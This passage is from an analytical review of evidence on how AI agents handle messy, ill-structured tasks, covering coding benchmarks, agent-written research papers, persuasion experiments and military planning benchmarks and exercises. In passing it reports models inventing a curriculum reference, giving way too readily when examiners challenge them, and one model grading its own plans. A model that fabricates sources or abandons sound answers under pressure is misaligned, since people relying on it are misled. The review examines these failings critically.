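Messier tasks improved as fast as cleaner ones but stayed behind. Between January 2023 and May 2025, success on tasks under an hour rose by 40 percentage points in both the messier and the cleaner half. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* argues that the messier half should have been the headline result, since no model exceeded 30 per cent on it. That figure is low partly because messier tasks tended to be longer. The 40-point rise implies that the best models reached at least 40 per cent on messier tasks under an hour.

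None of the tasks was very messy. The average messiness score was 3.2 out of 16 and no task scored above 8, while Kwa and colleagues estimate that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. The study therefore provides little evidence about the work that most resembles an ill-structured problem.

METR does not appear to have repeated the ratings with newer models, and its *Notes* lists no such analysis. A repeat on the same tasks would reveal little by now. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) acknowledges that even METR's enlarged set contains relatively few tasks that the latest models cannot do. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where METR publishes new measurements, still cites the original finding and warns that its tasks are much "cleaner" than paid work. In a note for METR (2026), Kwa writes that this problem is hard to fix because developers can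 train a model on any task that a program can grade, so a benchmark with automatic grading will tend to overestimate performance elsewhere.

Agents have become very good at long tasks with precise instructions. In April 2026, METR reported early results from MirrorCode, a benchmark on which agents completed coding tasks that would take a person weeks. *Exploring the capabilities spike with METR's time horizon* quotes METR's guess that agents do better on MirrorCode because its tasks have a precise specification that a program can check, or because companies already train on similar tasks. The same analysis tested whether simple properties of tasks explain where agents do well, and found little or no support for any of them. Its author mostly blames the method and the data, so the result is only weak evidence against METR's guess, but nobody has yet confirmed that guess with numbers.

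### Code that passes its tests

Another way to look for the gap is to have a program and then a person grade the same work. In METR's *Research Update* (2025), an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. The tasks had taken the projects' developers 1.3 hours on average. The agent never saw the developers' tests, and its code passed all of them in 38 per cent of attempts.

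METR's staff then read one solution for each of 15 tasks and asked whether the project could accept it as it was. They found none acceptable, including the four that had passed every test. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three had formatting problems, and one did not do its main job correctly. The reviewers estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix a solution that had passed, about a third of the time it took to do the whole task by hand.

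Passing tests can overstate how useful code is because a test only checks what a program does with certain inputs. The project also needs code that its developers can read, maintain and build on. But much of what the agent neglected was well-structured. A project's formatting rules, for example, are definite, and a program can usually check them. METR suggests that a reminder about documentation would fix some of the failures individually. The comparison is stronger evidence that automatic scores miss some requirements than that agents cannot handle vague goals.

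The sample was also small, the projects had unusually high standards, and the reviewers were not the people who run them. A larger follow-up, METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), fixed several of these problems. It drew on SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark built from real pull requests (PRs), which are proposed changes to a shared body of code. Four maintainers (the people who decide whether to merge a PR) from three of the benchmark's projects reviewed 296 AI-written changes without being told who or what had written them. The changes came from five models, the newest being GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

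The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted, and this time they accepted only 68 per cent. METR used that figure to correct for inconsistent or unusually strict reviewing. Suppose a model's changes pass the tests on 60 of 100 tasks and maintainers accept 24 of those changes. Dividing 24 by 0.68 gives an adjusted score of 35, so the gap between the test score and the maintainers' score is 25 points instead of 36.

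Even after this correction, maintainers would have rejected about half of the changes that passed the tests. The table shows the average gap between the two scores and how fast it grew, with standard errors in brackets.

| Comparison | Average gap (points) | Growth of the gap (points per year) |
|---|---|---|
| All five models, adjusted | 24.2 (2.7) | 9.6 (5.5) |
| All five models, unadjusted | 34.9 (2.2) | 15.5 (4.6) |
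| Only models that led at their release, adjusted | 20.6 (3.0) | 4.1 (12.1) |

The gap is well established for these models, but its growth is not. When only the leading models are included, the growth is much smaller than its standard error, and in scikit-learn, one of the three projects, the gap seemed to shrink. There is no sign in these figures that the gap was closing by late 2025, but they don't establish whether it was widening.

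METR does not claim that this is a limit on what the models can do. Each agent had a single attempt, while a human developer would normally revise the change after hearing the maintainers' objections. Better instructions might also have prevented many of the style problems. Several newer generations of models have since been released, and no comparable review covers them.

### Two unanswered research questions

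No program can test whether a research paper is worth publishing, and even expert reviewers disagree about it. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) therefore use reviewers who already know the research question well, in what they call a shadow evaluation. An agent receives the central question of a good paper that is not yet public, so it cannot look up the answer, and writes its own paper about it. The researchers who wrote the original, having spent months on the question, then review the agent's paper as they would a conference submission.

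The researchers used two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. One studied the personas that language models can adopt and how to control them. The other studied how a model that works on tables of data could detect when new data differ from what it was built for. An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days for each question, $3,000 of model use, processors for experiments and web access.

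The agent did all of the engineering. It surveyed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced typeset papers. People stepped in only to fix a bug in the agent's software, extend the deadline by a day and ask for a more readable draft. Nine of eleven colleagues surveyed beforehand had predicted that the agent would get stuck on errors it could not resolve.

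Both papers were still clear rejections, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. David Africa, who reviewed the first, found the choice of experiments "bizarre" and thought the agent had made it after seeing the results. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the second, objected that the agent had tried a few signals from inside the model and wrongly concluded from their failure that no such signal would work. Both reviewers also found the writing very hard to follow, but they praised the literature surveys and noted that the agent's first hypotheses resembled their own.

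The agent lacked a sense of how much evidence a question needs. It tested its most ambitious ideas on small datasets that it had picked by hand or generated, and dropped the ideas when the tests failed. In the persona project, it planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Both projects ended with more than half the model budget unspent. The agent did check its details. When a new experiment seemed to overturn its main result on tables, it re-examined the statistics and found an error. In Li and colleagues' terms, it was good at verification but poor at evaluation, because it caught mistakes within a plan but did not abandon a weak plan.

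Criticism did not help much either. The agent could send drafts to a second copy of the model acting as a referee, which never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds. Its reports contained many of the points that Africa and Nguyen later made, but mixed them with minor complaints. The agent responded by narrowing its claims and adding caveats. Both papers deserved rejection, so a referee that rejected everything would have done just as well. The verdicts therefore do not show that models can already recognise good research and only need to learn to produce it.

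Two cases prove very little about how often agents fail. The colleagues surveyed before the experiment gave the agent a median 30 per cent chance of earning at least a weak acceptance. If that was right and the two projects were independent, both would fail 49 per cent of the time (0.7²), so two failures hardly count against the forecast. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. No human team attempted the same questions in six days, and leading conferences reject most papers that people submit.

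The description of how the agent failed is more convincing than any failure rate. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol and different agent software, and saw nearly all of the same problems. They plan to test newer models, including Claude Opus 5. *Three years of progress in 500 lines of code* gives some reason to expect improvement. It tested 12 models spanning three years on a research-reproduction task and found that an ability that seemed to appear suddenly had been growing steadily, which partial scores would have shown. But this was only one task, and reproducing a result is less open-ended than finding one.

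### How much help agents need

Companies have far more cases than any outside study, although they choose what to publish. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) announced that the company had reached its goal of an automated "research intern". The definition covers "well-defined research tasks" under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Success rates on the tasks its researchers gave coding agents generally rose between January and July. But over the preceding six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

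The figure covers only successes. If 60 of 100 such tasks succeeded, fewer than 30 would have done so without help. But an intervention doesn't prove that the agent would have failed alone. The researcher may have changed their mind about what they wanted, as people often do when they see a first draft.

OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge the outcomes and left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. Those tasks probably had the vaguest goals, so the success rates may overstate how well the agents handle ill-structured problems. Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning, and people still decided which questions to pursue and which results to believe. The figures fit what Kirgis and colleagues saw, but they can't be used to separate the effect of a vague goal from that of a long task.

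### Persuasion as a counterexample

Persuasion is open-ended, and AI systems are already better at it than experts, at least in writing. A conversation about politics has no complete list of permitted moves. A persuader may quote a statistic, tell a story, concede a point or ask a question. They also have to work out what matters to a stranger.

Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four experiments with 18,978 conversations and fixed their plans in advance. The human persuaders included ordinary people, winners of an online persuasion tournament, professional canvassers and world championship debaters. The AI systems were reliably more persuasive than the experts, even when the experts chose their own issues, did research beforehand, practised for hours and could win £1,000 bonuses. The advantage persisted after the experts trained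 against the AI that beat them and saw what it would have written at key moments.

The outcome of persuasion is measurable. A researcher can ask people how strongly they agree with a statement before and after a conversation. If agreement rises from 50 to 58 on a scale of 100, and from 50 to 51 among people who talked about something else, the conversation raised agreement by about 7 points. One person's answer is noisy, but thousands of conversations give a reliable average. Persuasion therefore has a goal and a test, and lacks only a fixed set of moves and full knowledge of the other person. The research questions also had no fixed set of moves, but they had no agreed test of when the evidence was good enough.

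This suggests that current systems struggle more without a test for success than without a list of moves. Other results are consistent with this. Kirgis and colleagues list several projects in which agents beat human experts at AI research when the aim was to improve a fixed score, such as the speed of training a small language model. The weeks-long coding tasks in MirrorCode also came with a precise specification. A clear test lets an agent check which attempts work and lets developers train on the task with verifiable rewards.

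But persuasion may suit language models for other reasons. Hackenburg and colleagues found converging evidence that the AI's advantage came from supplying large amounts of information very quickly. When they limited it to human speed and message length, the coached experts could match it. The AI also doesn't receive the final measurement during the conversation and has to rely on the other person's replies, so a measurable outcome would help it mainly through earlier training or selection by its developers.

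Choosing a measure also means deciding what counts as success, which real persuaders have to decide for themselves. A canvasser may care less about changing a voter's opinion immediately than about whether the voter still agrees in a month or feels manipulated. An AI could win on one of these measures and lose on another.

Conversations and research papers differ in far more than whether agents have a test to work against. A cleaner experiment would give agents two versions of the question about tables of data. One would ask for a publishable paper, as before, and the other for a detector that scores as high as possible on a hidden collection of altered datasets. Experts would then judge the methods without knowing which version each came from. If the methods from the second version were much better, the missing test would be the likely cause of the first version's weaker results. If both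 sets were equally weak, agents would seem to lack ideas as well as a way to judge them.

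## Military planning: exercises, examinations and benchmarks

Military planning combines most of the difficulties that earlier experiments tested separately. An order may leave out its purpose, reports from the field may conflict, and the enemy makes plans too. Planning also involves a lot of ordinary arithmetic, so a model may produce a bad plan either because it got a travel time wrong or because it misunderstood what mattered. These failures need different remedies, but published trials seldom separate them.

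### From a mission to an order

The US Army's planning method, the military decision-making process, has seven steps. A headquarters receives a mission, analyses it, develops several courses of action, wargames them, compares them, gets the commander's approval for one, and writes the order. In the wargaming step, the staff usually talks through a plan move by move while someone plays the enemy. A headquarters should use no more than a third of the available time and leave the rest to its subordinate units, so a brigade that expects an attack in 72 hours has 24 hours to issue its order.

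Most steps contain both well-structured and ill-structured work, as the order to delay an enemy at a river shows.

| Step | Well-structured work | Ill-structured work |
|---|---|---|
| Receiving the mission | Listing deadlines and dividing up the time | Deciding which questions can't wait |
| Mission analysis | Finding the stated tasks, calculating travel times and fuel | Working out why the commander wants the delay and what the enemy intends |
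| Developing courses of action | Checking that each unit can reach its position in time | Choosing where to fight and what to keep in reserve |
| Wargaming | Counting vehicles, ammunition and hours | Judging how the enemy would respond |
| Comparison | Adding up scores | Choosing the criteria and their weights |
| Approval | Confirming that the plan obeys higher orders | Accepting a risk to soldiers and civilians |
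| Writing the order | Keeping names, times and format consistent | Explaining the purpose so that units can improvise |

In the comparison step, exact arithmetic can hide an open question about how much each criterion should count, which a spreadsheet can't answer. Suppose the staff scores two plans from 1 to 5 on length of delay, safety of the friendly unit and access to the hospital. Destroying the bridge early gets 5, 2 and 1, and blocking it with vehicles gets 3, 4 and 4. If delay counts three times as much as each of the other criteria, destroying the bridge wins by 18 to 17. If delay counts twice as much, blocking the bridge wins by 14 to 13.

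### Cheaper prediction and the value of judgment

The economist Avi Goldfarb and the political scientist Jon Lindsay base their argument in *Prediction and Judgment* (2022) on this division of labour. They argue that machine learning makes prediction cheaper, where prediction means using available information to estimate missing information. When a good becomes cheaper, the things people use with it become more valuable, as cheap printers raise the demand for paper. Prediction needs data to work from and judgment about why the result matters, so Goldfarb and Lindsay expect AI to make human judgment more important in war.

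At the river, the staff may want to know whether the enemy will arrive before the friendly unit has crossed. The rule for deciding when to ask a question applies here too. Blocking the bridge is worthwhile if p × L is greater than C, where p is the probability that the enemy arrives first, L is the loss if it finds the bridge intact, and C is the certain loss from closing the bridge to everyone now. A model might estimate p at 30 per cent. If the commander considers an enemy crossing ten times as bad as blocking the bridge, the threshold for p is 10 per cent and the engineers should block it. If the commander considers it only twice as bad, the threshold is 50 per cent and they should wait. A better prediction makes p less uncertain but doesn't help determine the ratio of L to C.

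The argument explains why faster analysis alone won't make commanders redundant, and gives a reason to expect trouble when an organisation automates a decision for which it has poor data or no agreed aim. But Goldfarb and Lindsay wrote before language models were in wide use, and they were considering systems that return an estimate and leave the decision to somebody else. A language model asked about the river will recommend blocking the bridge, and that recommendation implies a view of L and C that nobody gave the model. Their economic point holds only as long as machines can't also supply acceptable judgment, and experiments are needed to find out whether they can.

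### The War College examination

The US Army War College, which educates senior officers, gives its students an oral examination after their core courses. Examiners choose three questions from a list of 12 that the students have already seen. For each, the student speaks for about five minutes and then answers follow-up questions for ten. *Can AI Pass the US Army War College?* (Boyce, Nagl and Wheaton, 2026) reports on MilBench, a pilot that gave four commercial models this examination in February and March 2026.

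Three panels, of eight examiners in total, questioned the models through their voice modes. The models received no course materials. Examiners graded them on integration of course concepts, strategic thinking and communication. Boyce and colleagues then converted the letter grades to a scale on which a B is 3.00 and an A+ is 4.33.

| Model | Mean grade | Lowest and highest grade | Number of category grades |
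|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.6 | 3.98 | 3.33–4.33 | 16 |
| ChatGPT 5.2 | 3.38 | 2.67–3.67 | 15 |
| Grok 4.2 | 3.38 | 3.00–3.67 | 13 |
| Gemini 3.1 | 3.28 | 3.00–3.67 | 13 |

All four models passed on their combined grades, which ranged from B to A. Students must also earn at least a B in every category, a standard ChatGPT missed with at least one B−. Six of the eight examiners rated the models' overall performance as average or better compared with graduating students. One said that no student was ever likely to be as comprehensive and organised as Claude.

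Claude's lead is less certain than the reported statistics suggest. Boyce and colleagues give a probability below 0.001 that differences this large arose by chance, but their test treats each category grade as a separate observation. An examiner who likes an answer will probably give it good marks for both thinking and communication, and examiners on one panel hear the same conversation. A standard correction for grouped data is

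effective number = n / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

where n is the number of grades, m is the number in each group and r is the correlation within a group. Claude's 16 grades came from three panels, or about 5.3 per panel. With an illustrative correlation of 0.7, they carry about as much information as four independent grades. The statistics also refer to 58 observations, while the table of results contains 57.

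A cruder check uses only the rankings, in which Claude came first with all three panels. If the four models were equally good, the same one would come first all three times in about 6 per cent of cases. This is decent evidence that Claude did better in this format, but the format matters. Claude spoke for nine or ten minutes in reply to one panel's questions, while the others often stopped after 30 to 60 seconds, even when the examiners had asked for five minutes. Gemini's voice became garbled after 10 to 15 minutes, which lowered its grades.

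Bias could also have affected whether the models passed. All eight examiners knew they were grading AI, and before the examinations they predicted grades between B+ and A−, close to what they later awarded. They may have been good forecasters, or their expectations may have influenced the grades. One examiner gave every model grades in the A range and then described the performance in a survey as below average to failing. The panels also did not examine any students under the same conditions. Boyce and colleagues recommend having examiners grade anonymous transcripts, which would remove much of this doubt, especially if some of the transcripts came from students.

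The follow-up questions exposed weaknesses that a written test might have missed. ChatGPT cited an outdated procurement process as current and made up a reference to the college's curriculum. Every model tended to give way when an examiner challenged it. Claude, for example, replied "Of course. You're right." when told of a planning error. Giving way is the correct response to a valid objection, so this tendency is hard to interpret without knowing how often the examiners were right. Examiners could test whether the models give way too easily by deliberately raising a few false objections and counting how often each model abandons a sound answer.

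The examination mainly tests knowledge. It asks candidates to apply theories from several courses to a stated question, and the examiners decide when an answer needs more work. Boyce and colleagues acknowledge that it does not replicate the judgment that command requires. A planner at the river has to notice that the hospital matters before anyone asks about it. MilBench is good evidence that commercial models can discuss strategy at roughly the level of a senior officer's examination, but weak evidence about whether they could plan a campaign.

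### Two wargames and a missing topic

Boyce et al. cite an article by their colleagues Wilcox and Metcalf (2026) as demonstrating that commercial AI fails at abductive reasoning. In *AI Command and Staff*, Wilcox and Metcalf describe two exercises from July 2025 that used Donovan, a Scale AI system. In at least one of them, Donovan ran on GPT-4o, a 2024 model. Metcalf was also an examiner for MilBench, so the two sources are not fully independent.

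The claim about abduction comes from a crisis exercise in which Army strategists proposed a US response to a Chinese cyber-attack. Taiwan did not appear in the scenario, the students' papers or Donovan's output. The lead facilitator noticed the omission and thought that students had been neglecting Taiwan since it became less prominent in the news. Wilcox and Metcalf conclude that a system trained on existing patterns cannot reason about something without precedent.

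That conclusion is far too strong for the evidence. A possible conflict over Taiwan is among the most widely discussed subjects in writing about China and the United States, so GPT-4o had almost certainly learned about it. The model failed to apply relevant knowledge that the problem did not mention, which is the weakness KWBench was designed to measure. The students failed in the same way, but nobody concludes that they are incapable of abduction. Wilcox and Metcalf also use "abduction" in an unusual sense, to mean reasoning about unprecedented situations. One omission in one exercise is weak evidence about abduction in either sense, and they acknowledge that their evidence is "anecdotal and experiential".

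The other exercise shows more about how people use such a system. A team playing a wargame set in the Pacific asked Donovan for a plan as soon as the rules allowed. The plan looked valid but ignored limits on resources. Thirty minutes into the game, the players realised that it would not work, yet one of them still defended it, saying, "The machine said it was okay." They nearly lost the game because of the delay. Checking a plan against the available resources is mostly well-structured work, and either the model or the players could have done it at the start. This is a single anecdote, but it shows how a simple mistake can do more damage when people trust the system that made it.

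### How WARBENCH scores a plan

*WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of planning with incomplete information. Its team, which is not the one that coded the reasoning traces, wrote 136 scenarios based on conflicts since 1945, removed the names of countries and places, and limited each scenario to a single engagement. Where they could, they discarded scenarios that a model seemed to remember from its training data, but part of their check works only on open models.

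The paper tested nine models. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro were the strongest, followed by three large open models and then three small ones that can run on a laptop. The paper dates all the tests to January and February 2026, but Epoch AI dates GPT-5.4 Pro's release to 5 March, so either the testing dates or the model's name may be wrong.

In each scenario, the model plays a commander and writes a detailed course of action. The main measure is decision quality:

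decision quality = (targets + resources + timing + force preservation) / 10

Target selection and resource allocation earn up to 3 points each, and timing and force preservation up to 2 each. A plan with 3, 3, 1 and 1 would earn 8 of 10 points, for a score of 0.80. GPT-5.4 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek-V3.2 grade every plan, and their scores are averaged.

With complete information, Claude scored 0.84, GPT-5.4 Pro about 0.79 and the small models between 0.17 and 0.22. All models did worse in cities and in mountains or forests than in open country, and worse still when one side was much stronger than the other. Claude's score fell from 0.95 when the forces were nearly equal to 0.76 when one side outnumbered the other by more than three to one. These comparisons are between separate scenarios, so the differences may only mean that some battles are harder to plan for than others.

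To test robustness, Li and colleagues removed sentences from the scenarios at random or replaced some facts with conflicting reports from seemingly credible sources. The table shows the effect on Claude, the best model in the study.

| Change to the scenario | Decision quality | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.84 | – |
| 20 per cent removed | 0.82 | 2% |
| 40 per cent removed | 0.74 | 12% |
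| 60 per cent removed | 0.52 | 38% |
| 40 per cent contradicted | 0.48 | 43% |

Claude therefore coped well with the loss of a fifth of the text and fairly well with the loss of two-fifths. The paper's conclusion refers to a catastrophic collapse when 40 per cent of the information is degraded, but Claude's score collapsed only when the degradation consisted of contradictions. With the same share of contradictions, the smallest Llama model dropped from an already very poor 0.17 to 0.06, a relative loss of 65 per cent.

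The paper gives a plausible account of what went wrong. When a scenario lost its details about terrain and civilians but kept the troop numbers, models often decided by comparing the numbers alone. When reports conflicted, the models tended to follow one and ignore the other. They did not usually become more cautious or ask for clarification. Li and colleagues describe these as patterns in the outputs and don't report how often each occurred.

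### Does the scoring assume a right answer?

Li and colleagues say they avoid fixed answer keys because planning requires flexibility. Yet their rubric gives full marks for identifying all priority targets "correctly" and for an "optimal" allocation of forces. Someone therefore has to decide what is correct and optimal in each scenario, and a commander who would fight the battle differently may lose points.

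The problem is worse when information is missing. If the removed text includes the sentence placing a hospital next to the target, no planner can take account of the hospital without finding out about it some other way. With more than half the text gone, the best plan may be to send out scouts and postpone the choice of targets, but that plan could score 0 out of 3 for target selection. The rubric gives no points for asking a question or recognising that a report is unreliable. The models were also told to write a detailed plan, so their failure to ask for clarification may partly reflect the instructions.

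No officers attempted the scenarios, so the losses don't show whether the models are more brittle than experienced planners. Like the models, people should do worse with contradictions than with gaps, because a false troop count can mislead a planner who would have noticed a missing one. Random contradictions are also a poor guide to the effects of deliberate deception, since an opponent would choose which facts to falsify.

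The choice of judges adds further doubt, because each judge also took the test and Claude, which came first, graded its own plans. Its grade is only one of three, which limits the effect of any bias towards itself. If Claude gave itself 0.15 too much and the other judges were fair, its average would rise by 0.05, which is about the size of its lead over GPT-5.4 Pro. That would not explain the large gap between the strong models and the small ones.

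Li and colleagues compared model judges with human experts, but only on whether plans broke the law of armed conflict. On 27 scenarios, five candidate judges agreed with the experts 89 per cent of the time with a detailed checklist and 71 per cent without one. That supports using checklists for legal questions. The paper reports no similar check for the tactical scores, and the experts who wrote the rubrics specialised in military law.

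In one published example, DeepSeek-V3.2 had to plan how to reopen a supply route past an enemy-held building next to a maternity hospital. Its plan ruled out firing explosives at the building, but ordered troops to shoot at fuel cans on enemy vehicles, which could have started a fire beside the hospital. The plan also relied on the enemy fearing a helicopter attack during a dust storm, even though it said the storm had grounded the helicopters. These contradictions are examples of the mistake Simon warned about, in which a solver works on the parts of a problem and neglects the connections between them.

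The same commentary criticises the plan for making soldiers identify a hostile act before they fire at armed fighters, some of whom are children. It calls the rule paralysing and says it sacrifices the safety of friendly troops. Another officer might approve of the rule. People can correct the mistake about the helicopters by reading the plan carefully, but they would have to settle a moral disagreement before they could grade this rule.

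The legal results suggest that noticing a constraint is a large part of obeying it. Claude followed the law in 92.0 per cent of the cases where a legal constraint applied, and correctly mentioned 90.4 per cent of the constraints. The figures for the smallest Llama model were 31.0 and 25.4 per cent. All nine models rank in the same order on both measures. Stronger models do better at almost everything, so this doesn't prove that failing to notice a rule causes most violations, but that explanation would fit the results on unstated problems. A higher refusal rate didn't always mean better compliance. GPT-5.4 Pro refused 18.4 per cent of the scenarios and Claude only 8.1 per cent, yet Claude complied more often.

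Turning on reasoning mode in the five models that had one improved legal compliance by an average of 3.8 percentage points, but raised the decision quality score by only 0.02. More reasoning may make a model more likely to check a rule without helping it choose a better plan, although a rubric with so few points could also miss a modest improvement.

### A brigade that kept AI out of one step

The 3rd Mobile Brigade of the 101st Airborne Division used language models throughout a large training exercise at Fort Polk, Louisiana, in April 2026, where it fought a skilled opposing force and planned under realistic time pressure. The brigade's commander, Colonel Ryan Bell, said in a briefing that the staff did not use AI to develop courses of action because language models "don't really understand three-dimensional space" (Army transcript in Wright, 2026, *3rd Mobile Brigade Combat Team, 101st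 Airborne Division Continuous Transformation*).

The headline of Breaking Defense's *Army Air Assault brigade found AI tools ill-suited to tactical planning* presents this as a finding, but nobody has published a test to support it. Three captains on the brigade's staff, writing for the Modern War Institute, say that their plans officer never asked the AI for courses of action and instead worked them out at the map with the commander and the operations officer. Their reason also differs from Bell's. They think a commander has a duty to make these choices personally, even if a model became excellent at reading terrain.

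Bell's view deserves some weight because he had used the tools for a year, and he may have formed it during earlier training. The exercise shows only that a brigade can plan successfully without AI at this step. GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 make it risky to assume that the newest models are generally poor at spatial problems, although ARC-AGI-3's grids of coloured cells are much simpler than a river valley.

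The brigade found AI useful for the steps on either side. Software extracted tasks, constraints and deadlines from the division's order, and the staff could send a preliminary order to its battalions within an hour. Once, the plans officer spent 20 minutes describing the officers' plan for a complex defence aloud. A tool transcribed his description, and 30 minutes later the staff had a draft order, which the model had put in the correct format. The brigade produced three full orders in about 23 hours each, and Bell said that the time saved let the staff spend an average of more than four hours wargaming its plans.

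AI also helped with some open questions without having to answer them. The executive officer had a model generate pointed questions about the plan, such as what would happen to the artillery support if the main attack broke through half an hour early. This is a good use of a system with broad knowledge and unreliable judgment, because a useful question may reveal a weakness the staff had missed and little time is lost on a bad one.

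These accounts come from people who ran the experiment and believe in it. No comparable brigade went through the same exercise without AI, and this brigade also had more than 500 drones and a new organisation. The time savings are credible because staff work involves so much drafting, but the accounts can't establish whether the plans were better.

### Student planners in the Marine Corps

A trial at the Marine Corps Command and Staff College gives a rough idea of where planners choose to use a model. *Human-Machine Planning* (Chapa and Cantu, 2025) reports that a small number of students had access to a language model in four of the college's five planning exercises during the 2024–25 academic year. Students used it most during mission analysis and less in later steps. Those who kept using it in the later steps reported better answers.

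The pattern fits the idea that models help more with gathering ideas than with choosing between them, but Chapa and Cantu also offer other explanations. Students often preferred to ask one another, and many gave up when their first prompts produced nothing useful. Those who persisted may have been better at using the tool, so their satisfaction doesn't show that it worked better in the later steps. The evidence consists of surveys and usage records, and nobody measured the quality of the plans.

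Students were also more willing to consult the model about subjects outside their expertise. An artillery officer used it eagerly when the exercise made him a logistics or information planner. This is a sensible way to learn the basics of an unfamiliar job, but people may rely on the model most when they are least able to spot its mistakes. An experienced logistics officer would notice an absurd fuel estimate that the artillery officer might copy into the plan.

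### Errors that checking can catch

The Fort Polk captains saw several mistakes of this kind. Their tools gave units the wrong designations, reversed the order of lines on the map, invented names for control measures (the boundaries and points that coordinate a movement) and miscalculated travel times by 30 to 60 minutes. The drafts still looked polished, but the section chiefs caught the mistakes because they treated every draft as unverified.

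Correcting these mistakes doesn't require deep judgment. A program can calculate a travel time from the distance and speed, and compare every name in a new order with the names in the original. For a two-hour convoy, an error of 30 to 60 minutes is a quarter to a half of the journey, so it would be reckless to rely on a travel time that a model produced without tools. Wilcox and Metcalf report that language models were also unreliable at calculation and at reasoning about geography in earlier experiments at the War College. Connecting a model to a calculator and mapping software should fix many such failures, provided the model gives them the right inputs.

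Reviewers still have to check orders thoroughly, because each order contains many details. Suppose an order has 200 details and a model gets each one right 99 per cent of the time, with independent errors. Only 13 per cent of its orders would be free of mistakes. If reviewers caught nine out of ten mistakes, about 18 per cent of the orders would still contain at least one. Some mistakes would be harmless, but a wrong crossing time could send two units onto the same bridge. Checking therefore takes up part of the time that a model saves in drafting.

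Poor judgment is harder to catch because there may be no source to check it against. A reviewer can look up whether the friendly unit will reach the bridge at 17:00 or 17:30, but whether the commander should keep a company in reserve depends on what the enemy might do and how much risk is acceptable, and two good officers may disagree. Ignoring a contradiction between two reports falls between these cases, because software can flag the contradiction but somebody has to decide which source to trust or whether to wait for a third.

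Researchers could test Bell's explanation by giving models the spatial facts they supposedly can't work out. One group of models would plan the delay from the order and a map, while another would also receive verified travel times, lines of sight and supply needs. Experienced officers would then grade these plans alongside some from human staffs, without knowing who wrote them. If the extra facts brought the models' plans up to the staffs' standard, better software could remove most of the weakness. If the plans remained poor despite the extra facts, the models would be failing at the choices the brigade's officers made themselves at the map.

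## Wargames and crises with an opponent

WARBENCH grades a plan as the model wrote it, so the enemy never responds to it. A real opponent hides its aims, may bluff, and changes its plan when it sees the other side's. For example, scouts at a river may correctly report a column heading for the bridge, but the enemy may have sent it as a decoy. If engineers then block the bridge, the enemy will look for a ford, and the planners will face a different situation from the one they planned for.

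Two-player poker is well-structured despite the opponent, and a simple version of the river crossing can be too. Suppose the defenders can guard either the bridge or the only ford, and the enemy must choose a crossing without knowing which one is guarded. The table gives the delay in hours.

| | Enemy uses the bridge | Enemy uses the ford |
|---|---|---|
| Defenders guard the bridge | 8 | 2 |
| Defenders guard the ford | 0 | 6 |

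If the defenders always guard the bridge, an enemy who learns this will take the ford and lose only two hours. If they guard the bridge with probability p, the average delay is 8p hours when the enemy uses the bridge and 2p + 6(1 − p) hours when it uses the ford. These averages are equal when p is one half. Tossing a coin therefore guarantees an average delay of four hours whichever route the enemy takes, and no other p guarantees as much. It also makes a feint useless, because the defenders no longer act on what they see.

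This works only because the table is complete. Nobody can calculate the value of a column missing from the table, such as one for an enemy that brings its own bridge.

### Fixed rules and free text

*Shall We Play a Game?*, by Matlin, Mahajan and colleagues, reviews 100 works on AI in wargames and sorts the games by how much freedom the players and the umpire each have. The umpire is the person or program that decides the outcome of each move.

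| | Umpire applies fixed rules | Umpire uses judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Players choose from set moves | Chess, Go, StarCraft | Early "free" Kriegsspiel, some staff exercises |
| Players express themselves freely | Diplomacy, The Resistance: Avalon | Seminar wargames, Model United Nations, Dungeons & Dragons |

Specialised programs have beaten the best human players at chess, Go and two-player poker. They use search, which looks ahead through possible moves, or reinforcement learning, in which a program plays a vast number of games and learns to favour the moves that led to wins. Both methods need rules that determine what each move does and a definite result at the end. An opponent trained to find these programs' weaknesses can still sometimes beat them.

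The board game Diplomacy is a partial exception to the rule that programs need a fixed set of moves. Players negotiate in ordinary language, and Meta's program Cicero matched strong human players at the game. But players choose their armies' orders from a short list, and fixed rules settle the result. Matlin and colleagues point out that this made Cicero possible, because the negotiation never affects how the game resolves a move.

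In a fully open-ended wargame, the planner at the river could propose borrowing the farmer's tractors to drag wrecked cars onto the bridge. The umpire would then have to decide whether the farmer agrees, how long the job takes and what the enemy sees. Before language models, only people could play or umpire such games.

### A model as umpire

*Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models* (Hogan and Brennen, 2024) describes Snow Globe, software in which models or people can play the leaders and umpire the game. The umpire model receives every player's plan and writes a story of what happens next. Adding the sentence "Include unexpected consequences" was enough to make it introduce events no player had planned, such as riots. Its most common faults were repeating itself and inventing plans for the players.

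Hogan and Brennen argue that the game depends on the model's tendency to make things up, since somebody has to imagine the outcome. Relying on invention is reasonable in an exercise meant to stimulate ideas, but it makes success in the game weak evidence for a plan. A model umpire might rule that the tractors block the bridge just because the proposal reads well. Matlin and colleagues warn that the risks of bias and inconsistency grow when models act as both players and umpire.

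In one experiment, Hogan and Brennen had models lead two fictional countries that wanted the same province. They told each leader either to avoid war at all costs (a dove) or to put the national interest first even if that meant war (a hawk). They ran each combination 20 times, and each move covered a year.

| Leaders | Runs that ended in armed conflict |
|---|---|
| Two doves | 1 of 20 |
| One dove, one hawk | 4 of 20 |
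| Two hawks | 14 of 20 |

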